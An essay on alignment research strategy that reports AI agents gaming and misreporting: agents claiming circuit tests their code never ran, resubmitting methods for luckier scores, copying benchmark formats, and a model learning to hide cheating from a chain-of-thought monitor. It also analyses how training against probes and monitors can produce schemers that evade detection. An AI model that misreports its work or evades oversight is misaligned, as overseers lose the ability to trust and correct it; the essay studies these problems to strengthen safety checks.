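The best argument for waiting is that AI systems may soon do years of research in weeks. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls interpretability a dream problem for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an agent can test many of its claims by changing the model and observing the effect. In 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of single neurons in GPT-2. By late 2025, according to Tan, anyone could tell a general coding agent such as Claude Code to look for a circuit, and it would do so.

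The most impressive results so far come from other alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it could. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

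Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which the agents had worked on. The second-best method did well on mathematics but made programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company had tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, but it also thinks that such agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given, so their results may not carry over, which would make faster research less valuable.

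Chen and his colleagues addressed this weakness in August 2026 by making the agents improve several tests at once. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, and a small open model for each. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor, receive a score and try again. The score was

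$$G = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \frac{s_b - s_b^{0}}{1 - s_b^{0}}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $s_b^{0}$ is the original model's score on benchmark $b$, $s_b$ is its score after training, 1 is a perfect score, and $n$ is the number of benchmarks, between three and five. Each fraction is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Multiplying the fractions gives narrow methods a low $G$. For example, a method that achieves 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third averages 53%, but its $G$ is zero.

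For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the methods carry over to larger models, but it doesn't show whether they would work on a later generation of models.

The study also included 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. They had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after about six hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results,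 while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents are useful precisely because they can make that many attempts, and they cost about $4 an hour in computation, compared with $150 for a person.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. So an AI system can already do some useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least on problems that people have defined.

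The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which describes the result better. The agents could improve a score because people had already identified each failure and built several good ways to measure it. When the agents had only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. A hidden goal that nobody has thought of has no benchmark, and people mainly want interpretability for finding such problems.

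This is a good reason to prepare now, even for someone who expects AI systems to do most of the later research. The agents also relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach from 2023. Without the survey of earlier work that they normally read, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the figures are only suggestive. But if the figures are roughly right, AI systems doing research in 2028 will do better work if people publish more for them to read. A commenter on Gao's essay hopes that AI will automate much of ambitious interpretability and thinks work done now could help prepare for that.

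Work that AI agents will be able to do easily and well, such as labelling millions of features, is probably the least useful to do now. Building tests with known answers is more useful, because agents can't make progress without them.

### Who would check their work

Agents sometimes report work they haven't done, which can mislead anyone who reads their reports without the code. Tan found agents that claimed to have tested a circuit by disabling part of a model, but their code contained no such experiment. Another agent, asked to validate a circuit, only checked whether each component was on the list it had started from.

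Tan and his colleagues are building a second agent to review the first. It checks whether the code follows the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the results, and whether the findings still hold in new situations. The last check would be especially useful for the timing question, because it could show whether a finding applies to other models. It is also the hardest to define, since even human reviewers disagree about what counts as generalising. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewing agent.

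Monitors in the August study confirmed outright cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from these attempts. However, the agent that confirmed the cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it judged. They may share blind spots, so the true figure could be higher.

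Errors that nobody intends may be more dangerous. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a future in which each generation of AI helps to decide whether the next is safe. They think this process could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims.

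Alignment can't be measured directly, because nobody can give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and probes, then judge how well the results show whether a model is aligned. People are often bad at this kind of judgement, so an AI trained to win their approval will learn to make the mistakes they don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose those mistakes, but in alignment the first clear sign might be a dangerous model already in use.

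They also worry that several pieces of evidence may share the same flaw. Suppose five interpretability tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. But if all five rely on one assumption about how models represent lies, and they all fail when it is false, then a 5% chance that it is false means at least a 5% chance that they all fail together. Agents with the same weights and training are particularly likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than people could check for those shared assumptions.

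The argument also applies to human researchers, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, and people have not yet produced a reliable way to rule out hidden goals either. But it still weakens the case for waiting, because if checking becomes the bottleneck, as Anthropic also thinks it might, a large supply of AI research later will help only as far as people can tell which of it is right.

Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert catch the model's mistakes. In his example, a doctor asks why an AI suspects iron deficiency and learns that it relied on what is common in the patient's age group. She knows this patient is an exception and the model doesn't, so she can correct it. Researchers who inspect a model smarter than they are may have no such advantage. That makes it even more important to test AI investigators on planted problems, where the researchers do know the answer.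 A good collection of these problems takes time to build, and people can start before the investigators are ready.

### Whether interpretability speeds up AI

Understanding why a model works may also show how to improve it. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* discusses the worry that interpretability findings might advance capabilities faster than alignment, and concludes that there is no general answer to whether they should be published. If the worry is justified, early research could shorten the time available for safety work, offsetting some of the benefit of starting early.

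The usual example of interpretability research improving capabilities is Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a language model design that drew on the discovery of induction heads. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that H3 probably won't bring powerful AI much closer, because designs of this type seemed unlikely to become the best available. The paper still treats H3 as proof that understanding can lead to better capabilities, and as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research.

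Potts gives further examples but counts them in the field's favour. He says that research on oddities in the attention mechanism has led to many fundamental improvements in models. One such oddity is attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention although they carry little information. He also wants more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, whereas someone worried about capabilities would want fewer of them.

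People who aren't worried can reply that nobody has pointed to a leading model that owes its abilities mainly to interpretability. Potts's examples are the best challenge to this, but he describes much of the work behind them as informal analysis guided by intuition. Engineers who want a better model would do that kind of analysis anyway, so safety researchers probably wouldn't slow it down much by avoiding it.

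The risk of helping people build better models also differs between kinds of research. Google DeepMind found that SAE probes were worse than plain probes at detecting harmful requests. That result gave nobody a better way to build a model, but a theory of how networks store and combine concepts might. So the worry, as far as it is justified, is a stronger objection to trying to understand networks before testing the tools than to testing the tools now.

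Keeping the most sensitive findings private would reduce the risk without stopping the research, but AI researchers outside the group couldn't check the results or build on them later. Those seem like serious drawbacks for most tests on safety problems.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, but they show how these uncertainties fit together. Suppose a test costs 1 unit of effort, and its result is worth 10 if it still holds for the models that matter. A result found now has a 0.4 chance of holding. A result found in two years has a 0.8 chance, because the tools will be better and the models more like the dangerous ones. Let $p$ be the chance that two years remain. Then

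$$\text{test now} = 0.4 \times 10 - 1 = 3, \qquad \text{wait} = p\,(0.8 \times 10 - 1) = 7p$$

If time runs out, the researchers who waited never run their test, so they gain and spend nothing. Testing now is better when $7p < 3$, or $p$ is below about 0.43. Someone who accepts Amodei's earliest dates for powerful AI, 2026 or 2027, would put $p$ well below that. Someone who is fairly sure that dangerous models are ten years away would put $p$ near 1 and wait.

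The answer is quite sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Testing now is better if $p$ is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.43 |
| An early result holds with probability 0.2 | 0.14 |
| An early result holds with probability 0.6 | 0.71 |
| A later result holds with probability only 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A test costs 3, now or later | 0.20 |
| AI agents cut the cost of the later test to 0.1 | 0.38 |

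Cheap AI labour adds little to the case for waiting, because the test was already cheap compared with the value of its result. AI labour would strengthen that case much more if it made later results more likely to hold, which depends on whether anyone can check the AIs' work. The chance that an early result holds matters a great deal, so it would be worth estimating by repeating old experiments on new models.

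The example also assumes that a result is merely useless if it doesn't hold. Suppose instead that such a result does 5 units of harm, because a company relies on it and releases a dangerous model. Testing now is then worth $4 - 3 - 1 = 0$, and waiting is worth $6p$, so waiting is better however small the chance that two years remain. This is the strongest case against early tests, but it applies only when people treat the result as reassurance. A researcher who uses an early test to find out why a tool fails doesn't run this risk.

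Researchers can also test now and again in two years. If the later result holds whenever the early one would have, the early test subtracts 1 from the total value but adds 4 on average if time runs out, so it works like insurance. Doing both is worth $3 + 3p$, where $p$ is the chance that time doesn't run out. This is at least as good as testing only now, and better than only waiting if $p$ is below 0.75. If $p$ is 0.5, testing now is worth 3, waiting 3.5 and doing both 4.5.

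That calculation assumes there are enough people to do both. If early tests take researchers away from improving the tools, and the chance that a later result holds falls from 0.8 to 0.6, doing both is better than waiting only when $p$ is below 0.5. But early tests can also improve the tools, as they did with text completion in AuditBench. If such improvements raise the chance from 0.8 to 0.9, doing both is better than waiting whenever $p$ is below 1. People with access to the internals of the newest models are probably the scarcest, so the choice between testing and development is hardest inside the few companies that build those models.

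## Whether using interpretability in training spoils it as a check

An interpretability tool may stop working on later models because they differ from the ones researchers tested it on. A developer can break the tool much faster by training a model against it. If a lie detector fires less often after such training, the model may be lying less or hiding its lies better, and the developer needs other evidence to tell which.

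### From a warning to a rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known statement of this worry in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In the edited version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

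He doesn't say how large each part is, and much of the later dispute is about that. He also lists a problem with using the tools only as a check. If developers learned that a moderately capable system was planning to kill people, he writes, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable system that wasn't.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Mowshowitz turned the warning into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process behind it or on the results of a technique that analyses that process. Developers need those results to detect misbehaviour, and he expects training on them to make them unreliable where they matter most. The rule covers the chain of thought as well as activations. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recounts OpenAI's 2025 finding that a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought learned to cheat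 without making it obvious in that chain of thought.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Nanda questioned the sharp line between training on outputs and training on anything else. He argues that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse stand-in than outputs is an empirical question nobody has answered yet. Using internals might also let developers base training on things that outputs don't reveal, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already behaved well in Anthropic's staged misconduct scenarios, so a training score based only on its behaviour there would have had nothing left to correct.

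Bronson Schoen replied that the difference is what a developer can still check afterwards. After training on behaviour, a developer can look for remaining problems in the chain of thought, and after training on the chain of thought, they can look at activations. But after training on activations, they have no deeper level to check. If the bad behaviour seems to be gone, the obvious possibility is that the model now hides it in its activations too.

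Nanda answered that "internals" covers many things. If training stops simple probes from working, more complex ones may still work, and if no probes work, activation oracles may. That is a reasonable hope, but a developer who relies on it needs to know which tools still work.

### What a spoiled detector costs

Even people who accept the worry sometimes conclude that a detector is useless unless developers train on it, because the only other response to a bad reading would be to stop building AI. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, disagrees. He imagines a developer with a list of training methods, 90% of which produce misaligned models, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks a method at random, trains a model, discards it if it fails, and tries again. The odds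 that the first model to pass is aligned are

$$\frac{10}{90}\times\frac{90}{10} = 1$$

so it has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%.

Now suppose the developer trains against the test, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to its weights to pass. Training will make that change in nearly every misaligned model, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment and the chance returns to about 10%. MacDermott compares this with trying to find a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so people who don't speak French can look up the answer before reaching him.

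Real developers choose methods based on how earlier attempts scored, rather than at random. This also selects somewhat for models that fool the detector, though MacDermott thinks much less than training against it does. He accepts that the approach won't help much if alignment is very rare or the detector is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter added that the methods might all fail, in which case trying another one wouldn't help.

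A less gloomy example shows what training would have to achieve to be worth the damage. The numbers are invented. Suppose 20% of models are misaligned, and the detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of aligned models. If $m$ is the share of models that are misaligned, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the rate of false alarms, then

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + (1-m)(1-f)}$$

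| | Misaligned before the check | Caught by the detector | Misaligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector kept out of training | 20% | 90% | 2.7% |
| Training only teaches models to evade it | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Training also makes models better | 5% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Break-even | about 3% | 20% | 2.7% |

In the third row, a model that passes is more likely to be misaligned than before, even though training has prevented three quarters of the misalignment, because the detector now misses 80% of misaligned models instead of 10%. To break even, training has to cut the odds of misalignment by the same factor as it raises the miss rate, which is eight here. If detection fell only to 60%, the miss rate would rise fourfold and the break-even misalignment rate would be about 6%, so cutting misalignment to 5% would be worthwhile.

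The example assumes that the company discards every model that fails the check. Without training on the detector, it would discard 26% of its models, and nearly a third of those would be aligned. A company that has spent heavily on a model may not be willing to discard it. If it would release the model regardless of the result, the check makes no difference, and the right comparison is between 20% misaligned without the training and 5% with it. The case for keeping a detector out of training therefore depends on the company's willingness to act on its results, which is unclear from Anthropic's system cards.

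*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* looks at the same trade-off by dividing misaligned models into weak schemers, which the monitor catches at least some of the time, and strong schemers, which it misses. Suppose training removes all the weak schemers. Some of those models become aligned, but others may become strong schemers. Strong schemers end up no more common than before only if

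$$R \ge 1 + \frac{p_W}{p_A}$$

Here $p_W$ and $p_A$ are the original shares of weak schemers and aligned models, and $R$ is the factor by which training raises the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. With 80% aligned, 18% weak and 2% strong, that ratio must rise from 40 to 49, so $R$ must be at least 1.225. With 50% aligned, 48% weak and 2% strong, $R$ must be at least 1.96.

This implies that developers should be more cautious about training when the monitor catches more models. If many separately trained models scheme detectably, training could turn many of them into undetectable schemers. This is surprising, because more examples of bad behaviour ought to make training more effective.

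The condition is slightly too strict for a company that would otherwise discard the models it catches, because discarding them also raises the share of strong schemers among the models it keeps, from 2% to 2.4% in the first example. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026) proposes the second figure as the one training has to beat.

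A developer can't decide what to do from either calculation, because nobody can count the misaligned models that a detector misses. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests training against some monitors and testing with others that seem unrelated, to see how much of the improvement carries over. One reader replied that there aren't enough unrelated monitors for this yet, and that companies have an incentive to claim success whether or not the training worked. Outsiders would find it hard to prove them wrong once training had made the most obvious measuring tool useless.

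### Four ways to train on a model's internals

How much detection a developer loses probably depends on how the tool enters training. The most direct way is to add the probe's score to the loss that training tries to reduce:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,p(a_\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $a_\theta$ the activations they produce, $p$ the probe's score, and $\lambda$ how heavily the score counts. Training computes the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect $L$, and adjusts the weights to lower $L$. Because this calculation runs through the probe, it shows exactly how to change the weights to lower the probe's score. A slight shift in the activations may lower the score as much as removing the lie would, with far less change to the model.

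Developers can also use the score in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write the kinds that earned high rewards. In the standard methods, the weights change in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(y) - \lambda\,p(a)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $r(y)$ is the ordinary reward for answer $y$ and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ in response to prompt $x$. The probe's score only determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026), which cites a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues, explains that this creates no direct pressure to write the same answer with different activations.

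The model is still under indirect pressure to evade the probe, because a lie that the probe misses earns the full reward, and the model will tell more lies of that kind. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor also affected training only through the reward, and the model still learned to fool it. One of Nanda's commenters thought rewards might even be worse than gradients, because training with gradients through one probe would probably teach the model to evade only that probe, while rewards might teach it a way of thinking that evades many probes.

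Another reply pointed out that companies already train chatbots with reward models, many of which are in effect a probe on the last layer of a language model, and that this doesn't seem to have seriously harmed interpretability. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a reward model is normally a separate network, so the chatbot gains nothing by changing its own activations unless its output changes too. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, gets the same protection by running its probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model can lower the probe's score only by changing what it writes, although it might still find wording that misleads the copy.

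A third option is to alter the activations during training, by adding a steering vector or deleting the directions for an unwanted concept, as Casademunt and Juang did. This gives the model no score to lower, but it can still learn to work around the change. Nanda thinks the outcome depends on whether the model has another way to do well. Casademunt and Juang blocked a misleading cue, and the model could instead learn a different rule that also fitted the training data. If the model can do well only by working around the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust.

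Finally, with any of these, developers can also retrain the probe regularly, perhaps every 100 steps, so that the model can't move a concept to where the old probe no longer finds it. This probably makes the training more effective, but it also worries Nanda more. After training against a frozen probe, developers can probably find the concept again by fitting a new probe. A model trained against one new probe after another may end up with internals that no such probe can read.

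A commenter doubted that the next round would be any different, since the model had so far only moved the concept to places where a new probe could find it. Nanda replied that each round adds pressure against being readable by probes at all. The commenter preferred to recompute the probe continuously and let the gradient pass through that calculation too, so that moving the concept wouldn't help the model. The model might still learn to store the concept in a form that no simple probe can read.

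Nanda also thinks the risk depends on what the model is being trained to do. Training it to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture probably does little harm to deception detectors, but training it not to cheat is more likely to damage them because cheating is more closely related to deception. So safety training may be riskier for the tools than training for ordinary usefulness, which is a problem for people who want to use internals mainly for safety.

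### A design in which the loop doesn't close

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models, unless the tools someday become good enough to catch every bad thought. But his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that the human brain does something similar without destroying its own detector. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so he infers that the brain's reward system responds to the content of a person's learned beliefs.

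According to Byrnes, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. The reward changes only the desires, so it doesn't alter the beliefs that the detector reads. Beliefs change when predictions turn out to be wrong, so a person can't easily stop representing a friend's pain just because it is unpleasant. A language model has no such division, and training can change the activations that the detector reads.

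Byrnes added a correction about a week later. If a person already has one deceptive plan that triggers the detector and another that doesn't, the reward will favour the one that doesn't, even though it can't directly create that plan. He also says human compassion is less robust than it seems in theory. A commenter suggested imitating the design in language models by applying the detector's reward only to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether such weights exist. The idea is a reason to study other kinds of AI, but it offers little help with the models companies are training now.

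### Goodfire's intentional design

The dispute became heated in February 2026, when Goodfire published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its co-founder Thomas McGrath. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* had already described hopes that interpretability would both catch problems in audits and replace some of the trial and error in building models, which it called "deliberate design". McGrath's essay explains how developers might practice deliberate design, and critics feared that doing so would ruin interpretability as a tool for audits.

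McGrath complains that developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, without controlling what the model learns from each example. His illustration is a piece of text that solves mathematics problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. To see both effects before they happen, Goodfire breaks the gradient down by SAE feature:

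$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_j(t)\; d_j \cdot g_t$$

Here $f_j(t)$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$, $d_j$ is the feature's direction, $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the activations at that token, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Training on this text would strongly affect features with a large $c_j$. In the example, these features include pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So", which have nothing to do with mathematics.

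A developer could then say "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and the system would leave out the corresponding changes. McGrath imagines a language model with a written set of principles choosing which changes to leave out for every example. He admits that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient is not enough, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. His principle is to avoid "fighting backprop" and instead work with what the training data pushes a model to learn. The essay lists methods that Goodfire draws on but does not give the algorithm that would make the choice. McGrath says current techniques handle only relatively simple behaviour.

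One critic argued that this would be safe only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part of the gradient, since the training pressure would otherwise shift to the parts they don't understand. SAE reconstruction errors would leave plenty of room for that. Another critic defended the slow cycle of training and testing that McGrath wants to replace, saying it gives us one of the better reasons to believe that nobody has optimised a model's internals to look good.

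McGrath acknowledges that using interpretability in training might compromise it as an independent check. He suggests using different tools for training and for checking as a possible solution. Tools used in training run constantly and so must use little compute, so he would use SAEs and similar methods there. A developer needs to examine a finished model thoroughly only once before release, so it could use methods that need more compute, such as activation oracles or AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

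He says the plan's main weakness is that successful tools tend to share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to violate one of those assumptions might evade them all. He therefore puts more trust in flexible tools, such as activation oracles, for the final check. He also says the plan is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used it in a frontier training run.

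### Researching it now and using it now

Nanda wrote his post partly to defend Goodfire against people who, as he saw it, treated research on using interpretability in training as forbidden. He doesn't know whether using internals to train frontier models would be good on balance, and he wants researchers to find out, for example by training a model against a frozen probe and then checking whether a new probe works or whether activation oracles still do.

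The first commenter to reply told him he had misunderstood the criticism. The commenter objected to Goodfire selling the technique to frontier AI companies, which would use it on models whose alignment needs checking. Another critic, who had been quite hostile to Goodfire, agreed that the research was valuable but doubted that a company with investors was the right one to judge the risks. So the two sides disagreed less about the research than the public argument suggested.

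They disagreed more about how quickly research on the technique would lead companies to use it. Nanda expected frontier companies to adopt it only if it brought major gains, because changing their highly optimised training systems would be a "massive pain". A commenter estimated that the change would take him a few days at most, since a probe needs very little memory or computing power. Nanda conceded that using a probe's score as a reward would be only fairly annoying, but still thought companies would resist adding anything to a training process that is so delicate and expensive.

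Commercial pressure might overcome that resistance. One commenter couldn't see where investors expected Goodfire's future profits to come from, if not from frontier training. Nanda thought a leading company would rediscover the method rather than pay much for it, and guessed it would pay at most $25 million. There are also only about five such customers. He would look for business among the many firms that adapt open models. McGrath said the leading companies would be terrible customers. He would endorse using the technique in a risky frontier run only after finding a strong solution to the problem of independent checks. But he wouldn't promise never to sell to them, partly because a good safety technique is worthless if nobody uses it.

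By July 2026 Goodfire had announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it with a method that uses probes as rewards. Going from an essay about a long-term research direction to a product took only about five months, which supports the critics' view that the gap between research and use can be short. The demonstration doesn't show that any frontier company has adopted the method.

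Schoen also argued that a company that wants to use a technique should have to show that it is safe, but that in practice others have to show that it is harmful. He expects companies to use any technique that helps with capabilities or deployment unless somebody has already shown that it causes obfuscation. By his account, Anthropic originally trained on the chain of thought, and OpenAI had to publish a paper to establish that doing so could teach models to hide their reasoning.

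If he is right about how companies behave, that is a good reason to do some of this research now, because otherwise nobody will have the evidence to stop them. Nanda thinks an outsider could easily produce such evidence, and says he would probably ask a junior researcher to do it. But he would also want proof that the damaged tool had been useful or that the training had failed at its purpose. In early 2026, he thought nobody had shown that using model internals did anything important for safety, except in probes that detect misuse.

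That standard is too demanding for a tool whose main value lies in the future. A deception detector might have no important use today and still be badly needed in three years. But training a model against a probe mostly makes the probe less reliable on that model and any models built from it. An experiment on a small model therefore does the field little harm, while doing the same to a frontier model could leave its developer without a check on the model that most needs one.

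The best time to use these tools in training might also come later than the best time to research doing so. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* considers a company about to hand over everything to its AI systems. Even weak schemers would be catastrophic then, and no later check would help, so it might make sense to train out as many as possible. A working detector is more valuable earlier, while people can still restrict models and act on warnings. The case for early use is stronger for less serious problems. The reply to the reader who wanted to keep monitors out of training argued that if a monitor keeps finding frequent but individually minor failures, such as sandbagging, developers learn little from letting them continue. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is also more open to training against careless work and cheating than against scheming, and says that companies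 that catch a model scheming should probably just not deploy it.

### What to keep out of training

Developers who train on internals have to decide which measures to keep out of training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes that they may train on any proxy for alignment, as long as they keep some unrelated measures for checking. Two measures can be related because they miss the same problems, or because training against one degrades the other. Either would undermine the check, and a developer might not notice the degradation until after training.

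It may not be possible to keep the measures used to check alignment fully separate from training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that very few things have zero correlation with alignment, so ordinary training already optimises many rough measures of it. On this view, some measures are better used in training and others are better held back as checks, and developers have to weigh what they lose in each case.

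People disagree about whether to avoid training on a model's internals or on its chain of thought. Schoen's argument implies that developers should train on the internals last, because they are the deepest place to look. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* favors training on probes over training on the chain of thought. Developers can reserve extra probes fitted to other data or layers, but if a model moves its bad reasoning out of the chain of thought, no monitor that reads only the chain of thought will find it. People can also read a chain of thought directly, which they could never do with raw activations. Favoring probes seems right while models still write down most of their reasoning. As they write down less, the chain of thought becomes less useful as a check and Schoen's order looks better.

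A held-out tool also shows whether the training worked, though one model gives little evidence. Suppose a held-out detector catches 70% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. In the earlier example, it would flag 22% of models if training had left misalignment at 20%, and 13% if training had cut it to 5%. The three or four large models that a company releases in a year are too few to distinguish these rates. Researchers could distinguish them by testing hundreds of small models, but would have to assume that the result also holds for large ones.

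*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* suggests a simpler safeguard. Companies should evaluate the last version of a model before it was trained using interpretability tools, and trust the new version no more than the old one. They should also make the old version as widely available as the new one, so that outsiders can study it. This preserves some evidence, but testing the old version can't reveal a problem that the later training introduced.

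Developers can also use a detector's readings without training on its score. When a detector finds misbehaviour, they can fix the flawed task that rewarded it, or describe the underlying problem in words and train the model on a general principle, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends. Anthropic did something similar when it removed suspect training data after examining Sonnet 4.5. These methods select for misbehaviour that evades the detector much less strongly than training on the score does, but the effect accumulates with repetition. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this to natural selection. Each round removes the bad behaviour that the tools catch, further training for capabilities creates more, and after many rounds the bad behaviour that remains is the kind the tools miss.

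## What experiments with interpretability in training have found

Experiments on fairly small models have begun to answer Nanda's questions about training on a model's internals. A useful experiment has to measure both whether the model behaves better and whether a detector can still find the unwanted concept in its activations, but many measure only behavior.

### Deleting concepts during fine-tuning

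In July 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues published Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, a method for controlling fine-tuning. They tried it on problems including emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

They looked for candidate concepts with SAEs and with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in which data vary. They read the text that activated each direction most and chose the ones that seemed to represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they removed these from the activations:

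$$a' = a - \sum_j (a\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

Here $a$ is the model's activations at one layer, and the $u_j$ are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The researchers remove these directions during training, so the model has to learn its task without using them. Once training ends, they stop removing them. The method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at that task.

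A much simpler alternative is to stop training early. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers saved a model every five steps while it learned to write insecure code. On average, it had learned 93% of the skill before any emergent misalignment appeared. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning still gave a better trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned, but it requires someone to find and interpret the directions again for each model. It therefore passes Marks's test of beating a simple baseline, though a developer might reasonably decide the extra work isn't worth it.

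The evidence for the method is about the models' answers, so it doesn't establish whether a detector for the deleted concepts would still work on the finished model. Nanda helped develop the method, and in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* he says only that it seems to "somewhat work".

### Adding the trait that nobody wants

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a counterintuitive way to keep a model from becoming evil when its training data contain evil answers. Researchers steer the model towards evil during training and remove the steering vector afterwards.

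They get the vector $v$ by comparing the model's average activations when a prompt tells it to be evil and when a prompt tells it not to be. During fine-tuning they add it to the activations $h$ at every token, with strength $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v$$

The usual explanation is that the vector already supplies the evil that the model needs to predict the training data, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. McGrath of Goodfire co-wrote the paper.

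If the explanation were complete, adding the vector should make the evil training text easier to predict. It did so only at low strengths, with the loss lowest at $\epsilon = 0.75$. At $\epsilon = 2$, the loss was higher than with no vector at all, but the protection was stronger. The reason is that the loss changes with $\epsilon$ according to

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L \cdot v$$

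where the sum runs over the tokens $t$. While more of the vector lowers the loss, training also pushes the model's own activations towards evil. Past the minimum, the vector supplies more evil than the training text contains, and training pushes the activations the other way to compensate. When the researchers remove the vector, that compensation remains.

An AI judge scored the models for evil from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning on strongly evil answers, the score was 91.7 without protection, 33.3 with the vector at $\epsilon = 2$, and 2.8 at $\epsilon = 9$. A random vector of the same length made almost no difference, so the protection didn't come from the model learning to be evil only when something disturbed its activations. The method also reduced evil in models that already had the trait.

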